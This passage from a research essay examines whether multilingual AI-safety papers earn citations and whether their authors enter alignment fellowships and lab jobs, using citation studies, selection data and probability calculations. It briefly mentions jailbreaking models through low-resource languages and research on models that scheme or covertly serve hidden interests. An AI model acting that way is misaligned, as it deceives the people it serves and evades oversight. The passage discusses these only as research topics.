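The gap remained within individual venues. Papers from the United States were above the median in all 13 venues examined, and papers from China and India were below it in all 13. It also remained within topics, which the researchers identified from pairs of words in paper titles. In this table, the ratios are calculated from their medians:

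| Topic | United States: papers | Median citations | China: papers | Median citations | Ratio, China to US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 82 | 7.0 | 65 | 4.0 | 0.57 |
| Dependency parsing | 96 | 10.5 | 68 | 7.5 | 0.71 |
| Relation extraction | 100 | 10.0 | 81 | 6.0 | 0.60 |

Neither comparison adjusts for publication year. If the Chinese papers were newer on average, age would explain part of the difference. Age probably doesn't explain all of it, since Rungta and colleagues found that average citations also differed between countries among papers of the same age.

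*All Languages Matter* came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent. If the citation gap in safety research is as large as in these three topics, the paper could have only 60 to 70 per cent as many citations as an American benchmark even if the choice of languages made no difference. A matched comparison should therefore also pair papers by country, or at least report the authors' countries.

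Rungta and colleagues found that papers from each of the ten countries cited work from their own country most. If safety researchers do the same, authors in Cameroon or Nigeria will start with few researchers at home who might cite them, whatever language they study. But the study counted only citations between Anthology papers, which excludes NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and preprints, where much core alignment work appears. The data therefore can't show whether alignment researchers also favour certain countries.

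### Citation gaps by language

In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) examined whether papers that cover more languages receive more citations. They searched for language names in the text of papers in the ACL Anthology, which then held more than 60,000. They ranked each paper by citations among those from the same event and year, which is another kind of normalised count. A few famous papers can't distort this ranking, because a paper with 5,000 citations ranks only slightly above one with 500.

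Blasi and colleagues compared two statistical models for predicting a paper's rank, one of which included an overall effect of the number of languages. The difference in expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts papers it hasn't seen, was −0.9, with a standard error of 0.6, so adding the overall effect made no clear difference. They conclude that researchers who work on more than one language get few or no extra citations for it. Since each additional language usually means extra work, this gives researchers a reason to study only one.

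Both models allowed the effect of the number of languages to vary between 16 research areas, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit in one area and a penalty in another. More importantly, Blasi and colleagues counted the languages a paper covers without distinguishing between them, so a paper only on Hausa and a paper only on English both count as covering one language. The study is relevant to a benchmark in ten languages, such as XSafety, but doesn't show whether a paper on refusals in Hausa would receive fewer citations than the same paper on English.

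The data also predate the multilingual jailbreak papers of October 2023. Those papers were security research as well as language-processing research, so a null result from older language-processing research may not hold for them. The null result is a better guide to papers that extend an existing safety test to more languages, which resemble earlier multilingual papers.

Both studies rely on the Anthology, but many papers on low-resource languages appear elsewhere, according to *Shoulders of Giants* (2024), a study of openness in language-processing research. If those papers have fewer citations than the ones in the Anthology, studies limited to it underestimate the disadvantage. Finding the languages automatically is also difficult, and the same study had to ignore 130 languages because their names too often matched ordinary words or authors' names.

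More recently, *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026) compared two ways of measuring how many datasets exist for each of the 200 most widely spoken languages: counting entries in major catalogues and tracing datasets through citations in research papers. Tracing citations can reveal datasets that researchers use but catalogues omit. The comparison doesn't show whether a paper on one language receives more citations than a paper on another, and no later study seems to show this, either for safety papers or for language processing in general.

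There is more research on the language papers are written in, but it is mostly irrelevant here because most multilingual safety papers are in English. According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), non-English publications receive fewer citations on average than English ones, possibly because many researchers can't read them. *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes* (2019) reports the same for readers outside the country of origin.

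Saier and colleagues compared English papers that cite sources in other languages with a random set from the same years and disciplines. The papers with such sources had slightly fewer citations, and 58 per cent of them had a journal or conference version, compared with 67 per cent of the random set. This might apply to some multilingual safety papers, since a safety paper on Hindi may well cite Hindi sources. But Saier and colleagues warn that they couldn't adjust for differences between authors, so the sources themselves may not be the cause.

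The authors' country is probably the hardest influence to separate from the language they study, because people often work on the languages spoken where they live. If papers on Hausa have few citations, the reason could be the language or where the authors live. A researcher could compare citations for safety papers on Hausa and on English by authors in Nigeria, then do the same for authors in the United States. A lower count for Hausa in both countries would suggest that language matters. There may be too few papers for this yet, since Africa, South America and South-East Asia together produced only 3.7 per cent of the papers that Rungta and colleagues studied.

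## Whether the authors enter alignment fellowships and laboratory jobs

If alignment researchers value multilingual safety papers, we would expect them to work with some of the authors as well as cite the papers. Some authors would then appear in the programmes that train newcomers and on the safety teams of AI laboratories. Nobody seems to have counted them. A count would be straightforward, but the result would be easy to misread.

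### Matching authors to lists of fellows

The researcher starts with each multilingual safety paper's first author. In machine learning, this is usually the student or junior researcher who did most of the work, and so the person most likely to want a fellowship. The researcher looks for these names in the programmes' lists of fellows and on the laboratories' staff pages, repeats the search for comparable English-only papers, and compares the share of first authors found in each group. Pairs from a matched citation comparison can be reused if the paired authors were also at a similar career stage.

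Searches by name miss some authors because the same name can be written in different ways. Yong, for example, puts his surname first on his homepage and last on his papers. Only positions that began after a paper went online can result from it. Yong joined Cohere's red-teaming of its Aya model in September 2023, a month before *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* appeared, so the paper can't be the reason he joined. All authors should also have the same amount of time after posting a paper to find a fellowship or job. If the researcher allows two years, papers posted after October 2024 are still too recent to include.

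In this invented example, each group has 100 first authors:

| | Multilingual safety | English-only safety |
|---|---|---|
| First authors | 100 | 100 |
| Applied to a programme | 20 | 60 |
| Entered | 2 | 6 |
| Entrants as a share of authors | 2% | 6% |
| Entrants as a share of applicants | 10% | 10% |

People who wrote English-only papers were three times as likely to enter alignment fellowships and laboratory jobs as people who wrote multilingual ones. The whole difference comes from who applied, since the selectors treated both groups alike. The published lists don't show this. They also leave out people who turned down an offer, and they don't show whether a mentor had invited someone to apply.

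Even a threefold difference could be due to chance. The 95 per cent interval for the gap of 4 percentage points runs from about −1 to +9. An 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gap would require about 375 authors in each group. The multilingual literature probably can't supply that many, since Lemofouet and colleagues kept only 50 studies. Combining several programmes and years would help by raising both shares.

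### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a mentorship programme in Berkeley and London, says that 75 per cent of its participants from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its mentors come from organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research.

Applicants for the MATS cohort that starts in January 2027 first described their background, answered short questions and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass this stage in the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments on models, take one or two tests of research taste and technical skill. They then apply to streams, each a research agenda with one or more mentors. The mentors rank the applicants, often after interviews and work tests, and the applicants rank the streams. MATS makes offers by matching the two sets of rankings.

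Mentors thus have a large say in who gets in, but most applications never reach them. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of data from five cohorts, describes the process for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied, about 600 reached the mentors, and about 120, or 5.5 per cent of applicants, received offers. A language model graded the first screen and then scored the applicants' materials. For the empirical track, the score combined research skills, technical execution and soft skills. The research skills part included a "relevance multiplier", presumably for how closely someone's past work relates to AI safety. The multiplier that a multilingual safety paper receives would measure its standing unusually directly.

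*MATS fellow selection* found that, among types of reference, one from an AI safety organisation was the strongest predictor of selection. A student whose referees are professors of language processing would lack this advantage. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author within their own group, and if language specialists do the same, few will know anyone who could provide such a reference. A paper of any kind should still help her, since publication record was the most consistent signal across cohorts.

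A rejection from MATS is weak evidence of what anyone thought of a paper. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings, perhaps partly because most fellows had good scores and so varied little. Still, if a multilingual safety author is rejected for doing badly on the coding test, the rejection is not evidence about the standing of her subject.

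### Research topics and visas

Mentors also set the topics. The streams that MATS describes for its empirical track in autumn 2026 include ones on dangerous-capability tests in biology and chemistry, monitors for scheming, and "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly serves someone's interests. None of these is about languages. Fellows in the Anthropic stream have more freedom, because they can propose projects as well as choose from the mentors' ideas.

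MATS expects applicants to this track to explain how a line of work reduces the risks from the most advanced models, not just whether it would publish well. An author who argues that attackers can use rare languages to get past safeguards will find this easier than one who argues that Hausa speakers deserve equal protection. Both may be right, but the first argument is closer to the programme's purpose.

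MATS is open to applicants of any nationality who will be at least 18 when the programme starts, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that roughly half of fellows are international. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the programme provides J-1 visas for the United States but no visa support for London. It suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa, but this helps only those who can work in Britain without that support. Remote participation depends mainly on the mentor.

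Applicants who aren't native speakers of English could also lose out if they use language models, even only to polish their English. MATS bans language models in applications unless a particular test allows them, and it may disqualify people who break the rule. In the summer 2026 data, applicants whose text a detector had marked as machine-written did worse, although reviewers weren't explicitly penalising such text.

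### Fellowships at Anthropic, at OpenAI and in Cape Town

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Fellows choose and help shape projects that Anthropic's researchers suggest. The current research areas include scalable oversight, adversarial robustness, AI control, interpretability and model welfare. Multilingual safety is not on the list but could fit under adversarial robustness. One earlier fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks given only a handful of examples, and a natural question is whether it also stops translated attacks.

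More than 200 fellows have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship programme since early 2025, and the company says over 35 per cent of those from past cohorts went on to work there full-time. The programme doesn't require a doctorate or published papers, so it is accessible to beginners, but a multilingual safety paper may give an applicant less of an advantage than it would elsewhere.

OpenAI (2026) started a pilot Safety Fellowship, which runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness and high-severity misuse, but not languages. However, fellows can produce a benchmark or dataset as their main result, and many multilingual safety authors have already made one. Fellows can also work remotely instead of in Berkeley, which should make the programme more practical for someone in Lagos or Jakarta. OpenAI asks for referees, so contacts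 may matter here too. Neither company's announcement gives the number of applicants, so their admission rates are unknown.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town has the lowest reported admission rate. It selected 11 people from more than 1,100 applicants, according to a 2026 newsletter by the Jinesis AI Lab at the University of Toronto, which mentors three of them. AI Safety South Africa runs the fellowship with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. It is narrower than a general alignment programme. Fellows could work on multi-agent safety, AI for human cooperation or gradual disempowerment, the risk that people slowly lose their influence as AI advances. Applicants could also propose their own project, according to the University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025), so a multilingual project was possible.

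The call for applications offered 12 places and the newsletter reports that 11 people were selected, but 10 took part, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. Someone probably declined an offer or withdrew. A researcher who had only the list of participants would not know that this person had been selected.

The average admission rate may also hide large differences between South African and foreign applicants. According to an online listing, *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, at least 30 per cent of fellows were to come from South Africa, although the listing carries a note that AI generated its text. If, for example, South Africans made up 100 of the 1,100 applicants and received 4 of the 11 places, their admission rate would be 4 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent for everyone else. Foreign fellows also had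 to obtain a visitor visa without sponsorship.

### What an admission rate of 1 per cent implies

Suppose that 30 authors of multilingual safety papers applied to the Cape Town fellowship and none got in. This might look like a verdict on their work. But if each had an independent 1 per cent chance:

chance that none gets in = (1 − 0.01)^30 = 0.74

Even with completely fair selection, all 30 would fail about three times out of four. Researchers usually start to doubt chance as an explanation when its probability is below 5 per cent. To reach that point, the number of applicants, n, has to satisfy:

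(1 − 0.01)^n < 0.05

n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

So at least 299 multilingual safety authors would have to apply before finding none among those admitted became informative. Fewer would be needed for programmes with higher admission rates. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 14 fellows from 240 applications for a separate doctoral fellowship. The last three columns of this table are calculated from the numbers of applicants and places.

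| Programme | Applicants | Places or offers | Admission rate | Chance that none of 30 gets in | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, 2026 | 1,100 | 11 | 1.0% | 74% | 299 |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,200 | 120 | 5.5% | 19% | 54 |
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | 16% | 50 |

MATS is therefore a much better place to look for a disadvantage. But the last column gives the number of applicants, and only some authors apply. If one in five applied, 54 applicants would mean about 270 authors.

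People with a published safety paper probably have a better chance of being accepted than the average applicant, so finding none of them among those accepted is stronger evidence than the average rate would suggest. If their chance at the Cape Town fellowship were 2 per cent, 149 applicants would be enough for a 95 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. The right comparison is the acceptance rate for applicants with comparable English-only papers, but no programme seems to publish it.

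One multilingual safety author among the Cape Town fellows would not show that the selectors favour the subject. If 30 such authors applied and each had a 1 per cent chance of admission, the chance that at least one got in would be 26 per cent.

### Jobs that involve languages or safety

The Frontier Model Forum wants more people who know both other languages and the most severe risks. A few vacancies suggest that laboratories mostly look for language skills and safety skills separately.

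Anthropic wants someone with a background in language processing, computational linguistics or multilingual research for its *Technical Program Manager, Research* vacancy, a post in multilingual AI. The job is to improve the quality of Claude's answers across languages, including low-resource ones. It involves building benchmarks and collecting data, but the listed duties don't include work on refusals, jailbreaks or misuse.

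Anthropic's *Applied Safety Research Engineer, Safeguards* vacancy is for someone to improve the company's safety evaluations. Experience with jailbreak research and benchmarks is an advantage, which would help someone who has built a multilingual jailbreak benchmark. The engineer would also study how the diversity of users affects a model's safety, which could easily include their languages. But Anthropic doesn't ask for experience with languages, and its requirement of at least four years of engineering would rule out many students.

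Cohere also separates multilingual work from safety in its research jobs. It has advertised jobs on its Multilingual team for people to improve its models' performance, and a research internship on making models safer and more inclusive. Its *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety* vacancy comes closest to combining the two, because fluency in another language is a bonus, but the job is to judge content, and applicants need experience in moderation or similar work more than a research paper.

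Five advertisements are too few to establish how laboratories hire. Someone could save every vacancy on the main laboratories' websites on one day and record which ones list safety research, language research or both. Repeating this each year would show whether demand was growing. The survey would still miss jobs that laboratories fill without advertising, for example by hiring their own interns and fellows.

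### What some of the authors did next

Yong's career is the best documented. He began his doctorate at Brown University in 2021 and became a research intern at Meta in June 2024, working on toxicity and bias in speech models. From July to October that year, according to his CV, he also worked with Meta's trust team on research into fine-tuning and the safety of multilingual models. On his homepage, apparently in 2025, he wrote that he was looking for a full-time research job in industry. He listed his work with Meta and Cohere Labs but no alignment fellowship.

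It is hard to say how much the GPT-4 paper helped Yong get hired. He was also a joint first author of the Aya paper, which won a best paper award at ACL 2024 and presented an open model that follows instructions in 101 languages. Even an employer with no interest in jailbreaks would have had good reason to hire him for that work.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* had three authors, all of whom have since worked on subjects closer to core alignment. Yong and Stephen Bach co-wrote a 2025 study of whether a model's written reasoning reveals in advance that its final answer will be unsafe. They found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activations predicted unsafe answers better than methods that read the text. Cristina Menghini co-wrote the honesty test that the 2025 Singapore Consensus cites. Neither project is mainly about languages, so a multilingual safety paper may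 be a first step into alignment research for people willing to change their subject.

The organisers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may have chosen Richard Moulange for its writing group for work other than his paper on multilingual safety. Tiancheng Hu, a doctoral student in computation, cognition and language, also belonged to the group. The University of Cambridge says he was its only researcher in the group and co-wrote the section on current capabilities. His background in language science evidently didn't keep him out. But he may not have written anything on multilingual safety, so he shouldn't be counted until his publications have been checked.

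Careers like these show that a path exists, but not how many people manage to follow it. Successful researchers have homepages and their universities announce their appointments, so they are much easier to find than people who were rejected from programmes and took other jobs.

### The route through Cohere Labs

Cohere Labs, Cohere's research arm, formerly called Cohere For AI, offers a way into laboratory work that doesn't depend on an alignment programme. In an old job advert copied by the website PromptHero, the lab said that its aims included providing research training to bring new talent from around the world into machine learning. It hoped candidates would have research interests including red-teaming and alignment with human feedback.

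Outsiders can work with Cohere's staff before they have a job there. Yong red-teamed Aya and then wrote the 2025 survey with some of the staff. The survey's two corresponding authors, Yong and Kreutzer, gave addresses at Brown and Cohere respectively.

Cohere Labs also has an open community with its own blog. In May and June 2026, the community published posts on stress-testing a multilingual model's safety and on a multilingual benchmark for children's AI companions. Another post describes how a member went from showing up to leading over three years. A newcomer could join a project of this kind, publish the results with other members and use them to apply for an internship. Cohere requires interns to have the right to work in the country of employment, so this last step is harder for people abroad. It is unknown how many members take it.

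A research job at Cohere would count as entry to a laboratory. It would be weaker evidence of standing in alignment research, because Cohere has reasons to value multilingual work whether or not alignment researchers do. A study of careers should therefore record the team as well as the company, and report alignment jobs separately from other laboratory jobs.

### Possible reasons for a low share

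If a careful count found that few multilingual safety authors enter alignment programmes, the most plausible reason on present evidence would be mentors' choice of topics. MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe their research areas at some length, and none of them lists multilingual safety. Authors could still be accepted for their skills, but those who want to keep working on Yoruba or Tamil would have little reason to apply. If this explanation is right, the authors who do become fellows will mostly work on other subjects, so searching for their names would find more of them than searching for multilingual projects.

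This choice of topics would lead to fewer applications, but there could be other causes. Specialists in language processing may not hear about the programmes or may assume they are for other people. Researchers could survey first authors about which programmes they had heard of, whether they had applied and what had put them off. The survey would be cheap and would reach people who never appear in a programme's records.

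Eligibility rules are less likely to explain who enters fellowships, since most programmes accept people from any country and OpenAI's allows remote work. They matter more for jobs. Anthropic sponsors visas but warns that it can't do so for every role. If location were the main obstacle, authors in Africa or South-East Asia would do noticeably better in remote programmes than in those that require a move to Berkeley.

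Some authors may prefer other employers. Companies need people to make their models work in more languages. Anthropic offers up to $405,000 a year for each of the multilingual and safeguards jobs described above, so a senior specialist has little financial reason to leave language work for safety. This explanation would be more plausible if many authors took language jobs without ever applying to an alignment programme.

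Low esteem is a possible cause, but no published evidence separates it from the others. The cleanest test would be to have experienced selectors rate invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant's paper tests a model in English or in Hausa. Lower ratings for applications with the Hausa paper would show a disadvantage that couldn't be explained by who applies, visas or career preferences. The selectors should also say whether they thought the paper less sound or only less relevant to their programme.

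MATS could use its existing records to mark which applicants had written a multilingual safety paper and compare their offer rate with that of applicants who had written English-only safety papers. Suppose that 66 of the 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had a multilingual paper. At the average rate, their expected total would be 3.6 offers, and the chance of their receiving none would be about 2.5 per cent. If only five had applied, the first question would be why so few were interested.
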